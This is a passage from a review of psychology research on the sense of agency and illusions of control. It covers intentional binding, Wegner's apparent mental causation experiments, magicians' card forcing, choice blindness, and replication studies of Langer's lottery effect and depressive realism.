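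Gutzeit and colleagues dealt with this problem by having people press a key in every trial. In one condition, a picture on the screen changed colour only after the keypress. In the other, the picture had been changing colour all along, so the change after the keypress seemed likely to have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change in the first condition and not in the second, but binding was the same in both. This counts strongly against using binding to measure felt agency. It is also a problem for the causal theory, since people who thought the picture would have changed anyway presumably didn't think they had caused the change. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that the brain may group any events that seem to belong to the same episode.

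### Binding as an inference

The causal theory becomes more precise if the brain combines the times of two events in the way it combines other cues, but only when it judges that one caused the other. Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, gives the estimate for a keypress that seems to have caused a tone. In simplified form, it is

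estimated time of press = sensed time of press + w × (sensed gap − expected gap)

The weight w is larger when the sensed time of the press is less reliable. A similar formula shifts the perceived time of the tone in the opposite direction. The two perceived times move closer together if the gap seems longer than expected and farther apart if it seems shorter.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, an earlier version of the theory by Legaspi and Toyoizumi, uses this to explain the magnetic twitches without mentioning intention. When each event happened alone, people in the 2002 experiment reported a keypress 6 ms late, a twitch 83 ms late and a tone 15 ms late. With a real gap of 250 ms, they should therefore have sensed a gap of 259 ms after a keypress and 182 ms after a twitch. If they expected about 230 ms, the first gap should shrink and the second should grow. Both did,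 but by more than this simple calculation predicts, ending up past the expected value at 198 and 240 ms.

Tanaka tested twelve models on 76 people, who heard a tone 0, 250 or 500 ms after pressing a key. Models in which people infer whether the press caused the tone best fitted the reports of 56 people, while a model that always combines the two times was best for nobody. However, the gap people expected between the press and the tone was usually close to zero, and their reports showed some binding even when there was no delay. If people normally expect effects to be immediate, the explanation of the magnetic twitches is in doubt, although people who always hear a tone after 250 ms might learn to expect that delay.

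The data from another 15 people best fitted a model in which they sometimes reported the wrong event. Someone who occasionally gives the time of the tone when asked about the keypress will seem to show binding, because those errors move the average towards the tone. Across all participants, the model that best explained the data included such errors in about 4% of trials. Some earlier studies may have exaggerated binding, though Tanaka does not conclude that it comes only from such errors.

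### What binding measures

*The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) objects to the common description of binding as a measure of an implicit sense of agency, a feeling of control that people have without reflecting on it. Researchers call binding an implicit measure because they don't ask people about agency, but this doesn't show that it measures an implicit feeling. Similarly, a doctor can measure sweating without asking a patient about fear, but this doesn't make sweat a measure of unspoken fear, since the patient may just be hot.

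In their virtual reality experiment, people switched on a light bulb by pressing a button, or the experimenter pushed their finger down on the button. Both kinds of press made the delay seem shorter than when people simply watched the bulb light up, and there was good evidence that they shortened it equally. If binding reflected a sense of agency, people would have felt just as much agency when someone else moved their finger.

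Some researchers still draw such conclusions. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, also from 2026, reports an experiment that found no binding and infers that participants "did not experience an implicit sense of agency". But the participants had pressed the button themselves, so the lack of binding could equally mean that binding is a poor measure of the sense of agency.

Binding may not be a single effect. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, cite studies in which people who showed a large shift in the perceived time of their keypresses did not tend to show a large shift in the perceived time of the tones. They add that implicit measures of agency often disagree with one another and with what people report. It is still unclear whether voluntary action contributes anything of its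 own to binding, but researchers who want to know whether people feel in control currently have no good substitute for asking them.

### Control without alternatives

Haggard and colleagues opened their 2002 article by describing the experience of free will: "we feel we can generate our actions, and thus affect ..." This describes the sense of agency well, but it leaves out the feeling that another choice was open, as does the comparator model. The model needs one goal, one command and one prediction, so it would work the same way if the woman's phone had only a red button.

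The model also can't explain why options seem open to someone who is still deliberating, because her brain has no feedback to compare with a prediction until she moves. That feeling must come from something else, such as the search through possible actions that McCarthy and Yudkowsky describe.

This research is better at explaining the feeling that what we do is up to us. It helps explain why the woman feels that she, and not the child bumping her arm, moved her thumb. Pacherie's distal intentions add a little to this explanation, since an action that fits a long-held plan may seem more fully one's own. But recognizing a movement as one's own is different from feeling that one was the source of the choice behind it.

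The comparison itself also doesn't explain why there is a feeling. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* points out that standard accounts list the representations and computations that cause the sense of agency, and treat the feeling as one more representation in the chain. People correct distorted movements without noticing, so the brain can register a mismatch unconsciously. The theory needs to explain why some of these comparisons reach awareness and others don't.

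Chambon and Haggard's hidden arrows may come closest to the experience of choosing, because they affected people before they acted. They also give a reason to trust the feeling of control less. When an unseen arrow nudged people towards a key, they felt more in control of what followed, although the nudge gave them no extra control. If ease of selection has the same effect outside the laboratory, people should feel most in control when one option comes to them readily, as it did for Wells's observers when they knew which liquid they wanted. Those are also the choices in which the alternatives are least tempting, so one part of the feeling of free will, the sense of control, may grow stronger as the other, the sense of having alternatives, weakens.

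## Can people feel they chose or did something when they did not?

Chambon and Haggard's hidden arrows made people feel more in control than they were, but those people had still pressed the keys themselves. In his theory of apparent mental causation, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they willed an act when they infer that their own thought caused it. Because that inference can be mistaken, he thought people might even feel they had willed an act that somebody else performed.

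### Inferring that a thought caused an act

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You get the idea that a branch is about to move, and it does. You look away and back, think of it moving again, and it does. You would probably start to feel that you were moving it. They think we come to feel that we move our own arms and legs in the same way. We think of a movement, it happens, and we take the thought to be its cause.

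You would not feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you saw a lumberjack shaking the tree. The theory therefore has three conditions: the thought must come just before the act (priority), fit the act (consistency) and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity).

Wegner and Wheatley could only guess how soon before the act the thought must come. A woman who thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it and then does it days later at a dinner party would hardly feel she had willed it. They suggested a limit of about three seconds, which is how long it usually takes the mind to wander. At most, they thought, the limit might be 30 seconds, roughly how long people can remember something without rehearsing it.

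A study by Wegner and Fuller illustrates exclusivity. Students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys while a partner's fingers lay on top of theirs. The students were asked to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the partner's behalf. They heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and believed that the partner heard them too. The partner heard nothing, so the answers must have come from the students. The students answered 87% correctly but gave the partner 37% of the credit.

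### The I Spy experiment

To test priority, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people think of an act shortly before someone else performed it. They paired each of 51 students with someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, as if using a Ouija board. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys, including a dinosaur, a swan and a car.

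After about 30 seconds, the student heard 10 seconds of music through headphones as a signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100). The scale had no option for a stop that the partner had made against the student's wishes.

The student also heard one word in each trial, supposedly as a distraction, and believed the partner was hearing different words. The partner was really hearing instructions, which in four trials were to steer to a particular toy and stop on it at a set moment. If the toy was the swan, for example, the student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. In the other trials, the partner let the student decide where to stop.

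Students rated the forced stops as more intended when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after, a statistically significant difference. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, reports a rise from about 45% to about 60%, and Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, gives a peak of up to 65%. Ratings averaged 52% for forced stops overall and 56% for stops students were free to make.

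Wegner and Wheatley left out many trials because the partner could not force the stop when the cursor was too far from the toy or already moving past it. They had between 27 and 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. If students who pushed against their partner were more likely to prevent the stop, the remaining trials would include too many in which students went along with the partner.

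Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words influenced where students steered. When students were free to stop anywhere, they stopped an average of 7.6 cm from a toy they had just heard named, and 7.8 cm from a toy when the word named something that wasn't in the picture. The words alone evidently didn't draw them to the toys. But students said afterwards that they had often looked for the toy they heard named. A student who was looking for the named toy and felt the board start to move towards it might well have helped it along. The check can't rule this out, because in those trials nobody was pushing the board towards the toy.

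Reimer argues that the students misjudged a joint action. Both people were pushing the board and responding to each other, so the students couldn't tell exactly how much each hand had contributed. That would explain why they gave such similar, middling ratings to forced and free stops. On this reading, they were wrong about what their hands had done, not about whether their thoughts had caused anything.

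Reimer compares this with a mistake Wegner once made at an arcade machine. Wegner was moving the joystick while a monkey on the screen hopped over barrels. He thought he was playing, but the machine was only showing a demonstration. Wegner took this as a case of feeling that he was doing something when he wasn't. According to Reimer, the philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Sven Walter reply that Wegner was in fact moving the joystick and was mistaken only about its effect.

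Reimer's reading is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the timing of the word mattered. If students were simply unsure how hard each hand had pushed, they should have been equally unsure whenever they heard "swan". Perhaps hearing it shortly before the stop made them push towards the swan, in which case their higher ratings were partly correct. Or perhaps thinking of the swan made them believe they had caused more of the movement than they had. The second explanation would be a modest version of Wegner and Wheatley's proposal, since a thought at the right time would still have made people feel more responsible.

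Another experiment avoided the problem of the second hand. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman report that people tried to stop a square moving across a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. Participants felt more responsible for the stop when the researchers had primed them with the position where the square ended up.

### Someone else's hands

Wegner and colleagues also tested whether people could feel in control of hands that they knew were not theirs. A student stood in front of a mirror with both arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood out of sight behind the student and reached through the smock's sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the student's would normally be. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave with the right hand or make the OK sign. Only some of the students could hear these instructions.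 Afterwards, the students rated how much they had felt they were controlling and consciously willing the movements, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

| Experiment | What the students heard | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (33 people) | Nothing | 2.05 |
| 1 | The helper's instructions | 3.00 |
| 2 (137 people) | Nothing | 1.74 |
| 2 | The helper's instructions | 2.46 |
| 2 | Instructions that didn't match the movements | 1.77 |
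| 3 (123 people) | Nothing | 1.82 |
| 3 | The helper's instructions, at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| 3 | The same, but 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
| 3 | The same, but 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| 3 | At the same time, while slightly copying each movement | 2.87 |
| 3 | At the same time, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |

The results broadly fit the theory. Instructions raised the ratings only when they matched the movements and did not come too late. Students who copied the movements under the smock reported more control, so sensations from their own muscles probably contributed. But those sensations don't seem to be necessary. Students who tapped their legs still gave somewhat higher ratings than students who heard nothing or heard the instructions late, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

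The effect is small, though, and no average rose above 3. Nahmias points out that the students reported feeling slightly more control than they otherwise would have, not that they were controlling the hands. In the third experiment, students who heard the instructions along with the helper, as in the first two experiments, scored only 0.2 points higher than those who heard nothing. Wegner and colleagues found a significant difference by pooling all four groups that heard the instructions early or on time.

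They also measured students' skin conductance, which rises with arousal and is harder to fake than a self-report. In the second experiment, the helper snapped a rubber band against one of the helper's own wrists before and after the movements. All the groups reacted to the first snap, but only the students who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second. Wegner and colleagues interpret this as empathy with the hands. But students who reported more control did not react more strongly, so the result doesn't show that they felt they controlled the hands.

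A later thesis, *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, used a similar task with a virtual hand and a brain–computer interface. It reports higher ratings than the 2004 study, but comparing two separate experiments can't show what caused the difference.

Nahmias suggests a way to produce a stronger illusion, though he doubts an ethics committee would allow it. Researchers would numb participants' arms, let them see that they could still move them, then secretly restrain their arms while someone else's arms made the movements the participants had been told to make. He predicts that participants would say they had moved their arms. But they might say so without having had the usual feeling of moving, only because they could think of nobody else who could have done it.

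### Pushing a choice with a magnet

In these experiments, people misjudged who had made a movement. People can also know they made a movement but be unaware of what led them to choose it. Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) reported such a case in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*. People chose which index finger to move while the researchers stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses. Pulses over the motor areas made people favour the hand on the opposite side of the body, but only when they responded within 200 ms.

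People were unaware of the bias, and the researchers concluded that they could influence the preparation of a movement "without disrupting the conscious perception of volition". Wegner and Wheatley say this suggests that the experience of will can be independent of an action's real causes. But they note that the researchers did not explain in detail how they assessed whether the movements felt voluntary.

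The bias itself is also in doubt. Mark Hallett, one of the original researchers, later tried to repeat the finding with two others in Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*. They failed, even with an improved design that made expectations less likely to affect the result, according to Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019), *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*. The 2019 team passed a weak electric current through the motor cortex instead, and also found no effect on which hand people chose. They analysed only ten people, so their result adds little evidence.

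Stimulating the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, may work better. *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex* (Hirayama, Koga and colleagues, 2021) found that a current over this area biased which hand 16 people used to reach for targets. But this finding does not show whether the choice felt free.

### Magicians' choices

Magicians can influence a choice much more reliably without the person noticing, which they call forcing. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* describes magicians who draw a three in the air and form a diamond with their hands while asking someone to think of a card. Other forcing methods rely on people's habits. The psychologist Alfred Binet observed in 1894 that most people who are offered three objects in a row take the middle one, as *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* recounts.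 *A framework for using magic to study the mind* notes that forcing can have large effects on what people choose, while unseen cues tend to have small ones.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, report on two common techniques for steering a spectator to a particular card. In the Visual Force, the magician flicks through a deck and asks the spectator to pick a card mentally, but shows one card for slightly longer than the rest. In one study, 98% of people picked that card. In the Classic Force, the magician holds out the cards and times the movement so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers as they close. It worked 45% of the time. People felt they had chosen freely with both techniques, and in the Classic Force they felt just as free when the force succeeded as when it failed. *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* describes tests of both techniques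 in one-to-one magic shows, where the magician asked, as part of the act, how free the choice had felt.

The people who fell for the Visual Force did pick a card, and nothing prevented them from picking another. But they didn't realize why that card came to mind. If they felt that the choice came entirely from themselves, they were mistaken.

Pailhès and Kuhn studied the Criss-Cross force, a card trick in which your choice is free but makes no difference. The card the magician wants you to take starts on top of the deck. You lift off as many cards as you like and put them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the deck across them, chats for a moment, then lifts the upper packet and invites you to take the card you cut to. But the card you take is the top card of the packet you lifted off, which is the original top card of the deck.

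If the magician instead lays your packet on top of the rest, the card under it really is the one you cut to. The researchers performed each version for 30 people to compare a forced card with one that the cut had determined. Only two people in the forced group realised that their card was forced. The two groups rated their control over which card they got about equally, with an overall average of 46.8 out of 100. The data were about 3.8 times more likely if there was no difference between the groups than if there was one.

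An average rating near the middle of the scale seems reasonable for the people whose cut determined the card, since they affected the outcome but couldn't have known which card they would get. The others gave similar ratings because they thought they were in the same position. They had also cut the deck freely, and their only mistake was believing that the cut had determined their card.

Pailhès and Kuhn's third experiment suggested that the trick works through attribute substitution, in which people unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they face. They had earlier asked 91 magicians to rate what made the trick work, and the magicians rated the pause after the cut and the distraction during it highest. But in the second experiment, with 90 people, misdirection made no difference.

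### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that what they received is not what they chose. As Pailhès and Kuhn describe it, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographs of women's faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the one they now saw. Most people did not notice the swap and gave elaborate reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

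Of these cases, this one comes closest to people feeling they chose something when they did not. Some of the reasons they gave were based on the rejected photograph, so those reasons could not have produced the original choice. The result fits Dennett's view that people work out their decisions after the fact, but it concerns what people believed shortly after choosing. They had made a real choice between two faces, and they could have experienced it accurately and then misremembered which face they chose. Failing to recognise a face seen briefly is also a fairly common mistake.

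### A scanner that seemed to insert thoughts

If people lose the feeling of control when they see a rival cause, inventing one should take the feeling away. Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University did this in 2016 by telling people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts (The Psychologist, *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts*, 2016). The scanner was a mock-up, but participants went through a realistic safety screening and calibration.

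In one task, participants silently thought of any two-digit number while the scanner supposedly read their minds. They then said the number aloud, and the researcher used a magic trick to make it look as if the number had already been written on a clipboard. In the other task, the researchers said that the scanner would put a number into the participant's mind, and used the same trick to suggest that it had succeeded.

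Participants chose their own numbers in both tasks, but felt less control and took longer to choose when they thought the machine was influencing them. The researchers repeated the experiment and found the same result. This time they interviewed the participants, who described a number that "popped in", "some kind of force", or a voice dragging them away from the number they already had in mind.

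The results fit the exclusivity condition well, but they don't clearly show people having control without feeling it. Someone who expects a number to arrive from outside may wait for one to come to mind instead of picking one, which could explain the slower choices. If so, the participants exercised less control over their thoughts than usual, even though the scanner was not influencing them. The researchers also excluded the few people who doubted the scanner's influence, so the results come only from people who believed in it.

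### From some errors to a general illusion

Wegner and Wheatley conclude that the belief that "our conscious thoughts cause our actions" is an error. They think unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, so the thought comes before the action but doesn't cause it. Similarly, a falling barometer comes before a storm but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure leads to both. As support, they cite Libet's experiments and cases in which people act without feeling that they are doing so, as in table-turning and hypnosis. But they also accept that the real and apparent causes of action "probably do tend to correspond" some of the time, in which case the belief is not always an error.

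Wegner later compared the feeling of will to a ship's compass, which shows the ship's course without steering it. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, replies that if the feeling alerts people to what they are doing, it has at least one effect, since it changes what they know. The comparison also blurs the distinction between the feeling and the intention. Even if the feeling of having willed an act does not help produce it, the intention that came before might.

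Nahmias thinks Wegner has shown when the experience of agency is an illusion, not that it always is. A hologram can make someone see an orange that isn't there, but this doesn't show that oranges don't normally cause people to see oranges. Likewise, the fact that students can feel some control over a helper's hands doesn't show that intentions never move people's own hands. In each case of illusion, something unusual, such as a hidden partner, explains the mistake.

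A defender of Wegner could answer that the odd cases reveal how the feeling normally arises. Nahmias largely accepts this. He agrees that Wegner's three conditions contribute to the normal experience of agency, but doubts that they are enough to produce it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman, Christina, who lost all sense of her body's position and movement and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only obvious cause, but she felt disembodied and had no normal sense of agency. Even if an inference does produce the feeling of agency, that inference may usually be correct.

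An experience is also not an illusion just because it leaves something out. When one billiard ball strikes another, we don't see what the molecules are doing, but we are not mistaken in seeing one ball move the other. For the same reason, Nahmias argues, people can experience an intention as causing a movement without being aware of the neurons involved. To show that this experience is always wrong, Wegner would need evidence that the brain processes behind conscious intentions have no influence on the processes that produce action, and none of these experiments provides it.

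Mele finds a further assumption in Wegner's 2002 book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will*. Wegner wrote that "it has to be one way or the other": either automatic actions are exceptions to the rule that conscious intentions cause behaviour, or all behaviour is basically automatic and the sense of will is an add-on. Mele sees no reason to accept that these are the only two options. An action might depend on both a conscious intention and automatic processes, and different actions might have different causes.

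Mele imagines asking people to decide consciously when to bend a wrist, and then to bend it because of that decision. If they can do this, the decision seems to be as much a cause of the movement as a starting signal would be. Mele argues that this holds even if they would otherwise have bent their wrists after an unconscious decision. Similarly, if a man's sister drives him to work, she is a cause of his arriving at noon, even if his brother would otherwise have got him there at the same time.

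That answers the objection, but not Wegner's main suggestion, that a hidden process produces both the conscious decision and the movement. Mele's imagined experiment can't exclude this, because the decision and the movement would occur together either way. He thinks better evidence comes from research on implementation intentions, which are plans to do something when a particular cue appears. If researchers randomly choose who will form such a plan, and those people then act differently from the others, a hidden cause already present in some people is unlikely to explain the difference.

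Plans also matter to the feeling of free will. Nahmias gives the example of deciding to get a beer from the fridge. He forms no separate intention for each step on the way there, but still feels that the whole trip was his doing. Wegner and Wheatley would expect him to feel little will during those steps unless the plan came back to mind. Nahmias says his experience is different, but offers no other evidence. If he is right, even proof that the last conscious thought before a movement has no effect would not show that earlier decisions have none.

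## Do people overestimate their control over chance events?

The students who felt some control over a helper's hands misjudged who had made a movement. People can also know what they did but misjudge its effect. A gambler who blows on dice before throwing them may wrongly believe that his breath affects how they land. Psychologists call this an illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over an outcome, especially one determined by chance.

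### Langer's lottery

The term "illusion of control" comes from a 1975 article by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, describe her best-known experiment, in which she sold 53 office workers $1 tickets for a lottery with a $53 prize. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that the tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Langer let 27 of the workers choose a card and gave each of the other 26 a card matched to a chooser's. Shortly before the draw, she asked them how much they would sell their ticket for. The choosers wanted an average of $8.67, and the others wanted $1.96. Ten choosers and five of the others said at first that they would not sell.

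Every ticket had one chance in 53 of winning $53, so it was worth $1 on average, whoever had picked it. Langer thought the choosers were treating chance as if it were skill. In Bar-Hillel and Neter's example, a shopper who picks her own tomatoes may well get better ones than the seller would have handed her, and buying a lottery ticket is similar enough to produce the same confidence. People then expect to succeed with a probability "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

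Langer thought that competition, familiarity and active involvement encouraged the same confusion. In another of her experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. She then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

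But people may ask a higher price for a ticket without thinking it is more likely to win. An office worker might ask for more because she likes the player on her card, or because she would hate to see the ticket win after she had sold it. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students and offered each an expensive truffle for swapping with a classmate. Thirty-six refused, but only five of those thought their own ticket was more likely to win, and four thought it was less likely. When the researchers offered students a similar exchange of pens, more than 90% accepted.

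Bar-Hillel and Neter think the students feared the regret that giving up a lottery ticket, unlike a pen, can cause. The results fit this explanation less well than they expected. When they varied whether people would find out that a ticket they had given up had won, and in one version removed the given-up tickets from the draw, people did not become consistently more willing to swap. Perhaps people expect to regret the swap itself if they lose. None of these students had chosen their tickets, so the experiments show why people are reluctant to swap tickets in general. They would explain Langer's result only if choosing a ticket makes people expect more regret from giving it up.

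Other researchers had trouble replicating Langer's result. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article in which Kühberger and three colleagues report four failed attempts. But Wohl and Enzle reported in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win.

### Measuring control

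Researchers who study learning usually let people act many times, so that they can calculate how much control people really have. The standard measure, which Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, use, is

Δp = P(outcome, if one acts) − P(outcome, if one does not act)

where P stands for probability. If a light always comes on when someone presses a button and never otherwise, Δp is 1. If pressing makes no difference, it is 0.

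Suppose a woman has 40 rounds to find out whether a button controls a light, and she presses it in 24 of them.

| | Light on | Light off | How often the light came on |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pressed | 18 | 6 | 18/24 = 75% |
| She did not press | 12 | 4 | 12/16 = 75% |

Here Δp = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so she has no control. If the light had come on in only 4 of the 16 rounds without a press, Δp would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

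The light came on in 12 rounds when she did nothing, which should make her doubt that she controls it. She might still think she does, because it came on 18 times when she pressed the button, and that is the largest number in the table. If she had pressed in 36 rounds, she would have seen the light follow a press 27 times, and would have had only four rounds to find out what happened when she didn't press.

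In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a task like this to test the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence on the world. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control over a green light when it came on often, or when they wanted it to. They underestimated the control they had when the outcome was unwelcome. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, a pattern psychologists named "depressive realism".

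### Frequent outcomes and frequent action

Later experiments confirmed that how often the outcome occurs strongly affects people's sense of control. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people without any control give ratings closer to zero when the outcome is rare. One explanation is that people pay too little attention to what happens when they don't act. Suppose the woman gives the rounds when she doesn't act only 60% of the weight they deserve (an invented figure). If she has no control over a light that comes on 75% of the time, her sense of control would still be 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the light comes on 25% of the time and she again has no control, it would be 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.10.

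Orgaz and colleagues asked people to imagine being a doctor with an unproven drug. Participants saw 100 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Eighty per cent of patients recovered, whether or not they received the drug. Participants then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The average rating was 57 among 51 visitors to the laboratory's website and 71 among 49 people in rehabilitation for pathological gambling, although both groups had used the drug about equally often.

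People who gave the drug to more patients also tended to rate it higher. Giving it often could have produced that belief by creating more coincidences, but believing in the drug might also have led people to use it more. Participants rated the drug and didn't directly rate their own powers as "doctors", so the experiment demonstrates a mistake about causes in general. This fits the view of Helena Matute and her colleagues, who regard the illusion of control as one case of a wider illusion of causality and think it doesn't require any wish to feel powerful.

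*Illusions of causality* suggests that how often people act may also help explain depressive realism. Depressed people tend to be more passive. If they press the button less often, they see fewer coincidences and learn more about what the light does when they don't press, so they could judge their control more accurately without reasoning any better.

Another possible explanation is that the other students weren't wrong. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Msetfi and colleagues found the difference between depressed and non-depressed people only when the light came on often and there were long gaps between rounds. During a gap nobody presses anything and the light stays off. Suppose the woman with the 40 rounds counts 32 moments in the gaps as extra cases of not pressing. The light then came on in 12 of 48 cases without a press, or 25%, and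 Δp rises from 0 to 0.5. On this count, students who felt some control were correct. But the button doesn't work during the gaps, so she can't learn from them what would have happened if she had left it alone in a round, which is what she was trying to find out.

### The failure to replicate depressive realism

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the light task with 246 online workers and 134 students, after registering their plans. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusory control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, participants had 40 rounds. For some, the button did nothing and the light came on a quarter or three quarters of the time, while others had some real control. In the online group, the more depressed people overestimated their control, the opposite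 of what Alloy and Abramson had found.

In an interview reported in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objected that this was not a direct replication. She said the new team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the weakest results, and had questioned people throughout the task instead of only at the end. She added that the non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control. That last point is a good one, because without an illusion in that group, the study couldn't show that depressed people are less prone to it. But a 2012 analysis of 75 studies had already found that the effect was small. It was 0.07 standard deviations, according to *testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, which would be of little use for identifying depressed people.

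Alloy's objection also raises a problem for the illusion itself, which should appear in most people if it is as common as textbooks suggest. The illusion may depend on how long people have had to learn and when they are asked about their control. In *Behavior and illusions*, Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018) had ten people click on a coloured rectangle that awarded points at times unrelated to their clicks. After one session of about six and a half minutes, the participants rated their control at 4.6 out of 10 on average, though the ratings varied widely. After the third session, at least half of them rated it zero.

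### Does choosing make people expect to win?

Langer's explanation implies that choosing a ticket makes people think it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, tested this in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, most of them online. Some participants chose a lottery number, a box or a chocolate, and others received one at random.

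| Task | Measure | Chose | Received at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of six lottery numbers | Felt likelihood of winning (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One of six lottery numbers | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| One of six numbers, all with a 35% chance | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| One of six numbers with chances from 10% to 60% | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| One of three boxes, one of which holds $1 | Estimated chance of winning | 35.6% | 32.1% |

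In the fourth row, choosing did help, because people could pick a number with a better chance. They bet more, so the bets were sensitive enough to show a real difference. In the last row, choosing didn't help, but the choosers still gave higher estimates.

This looks like Langer's illusion, but Klusowski and colleagues explain it by what people believed beforehand. Suppose 30 people out of 90 think, for whatever reason, that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while the remaining 60 correctly give every box 33.3%. If all 90 choose, the 30 will take the middle box, and the average estimate for people's own boxes will be

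(30 × 50 + 60 × 33.3) / 90 = 38.9%

If they receive boxes at random, only about 10 of the 30 will get the middle one, and the average will be

(10 × 50 + 20 × 25 + 60 × 33.3) / 90 = 33.3%

The choosers seem more optimistic by more than five percentage points, although choosing hasn't changed anyone's mind.

To check this, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. In one of these experiments, a third of participants gave the boxes unequal chances, even though they had just read that the chances were equal. The estimate for the box a person thought most likely to win averaged 39.9% before people had a box, 38.4% after they had chosen one and 39.7% after they had received one at random. If choosing caused an illusion, the estimate should have been highest after people chose.

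Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the three-box task with 3,064 people on a different website. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0% among people who had chosen a box, 22.2% among people who had received one at random and 20.7% among people who didn't have one yet. The data were about 50 times more likely if choosers and people with a random box did not differ than if they did. When choosers were compared with people who had no box, the data were about 22 times more likely if the groups did not differ.

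Unequal estimates were more common among people with gambling problems and among those who agreed with statements such as "Your palm lines impact your future." Monson and colleagues call these beliefs passive superstition, because they concern fate rather than a person's actions. The label doesn't fit every item on the questionnaire, since one asks whether people tend to choose a lucky number. Still, it makes sense that someone who already believes in a lucky number, even when she can't choose it, will choose it when she can.

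### Which forms of the illusion remain?

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues may have attacked a simplified version of Langer's view. Real lottery players pick birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already think some numbers are better, and being free to choose lets them act on that belief. This is a reasonable point about lotteries, but in making it Clark and Wohl concede the main point, that the belief comes before the choice.

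Neither team tested competition, familiarity or active involvement, so their results don't refute these parts of Langer's theory, but the evidence for them is not very strong. Some of it came from people's refusal to swap tickets, which regret might explain. Clark and Wohl note that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had struggled to reproduce her effects with coin tosses and dice throws. In the box experiments, people also had only a single try for at most a dollar, which is very unlike an evening in a casino.

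The tasks with lights and drugs differ because people learn from a series of outcomes, and coincidences can mislead them. The new studies of choice don't address this form of the illusion, which has much better support than the idea that people think picking a ticket improves their odds. The order of successes may matter too. Langer and a colleague, Jane Roth, thought an early run of luck could make people feel in control, while *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* reports that perceived control was highest when successes became more frequent over time.

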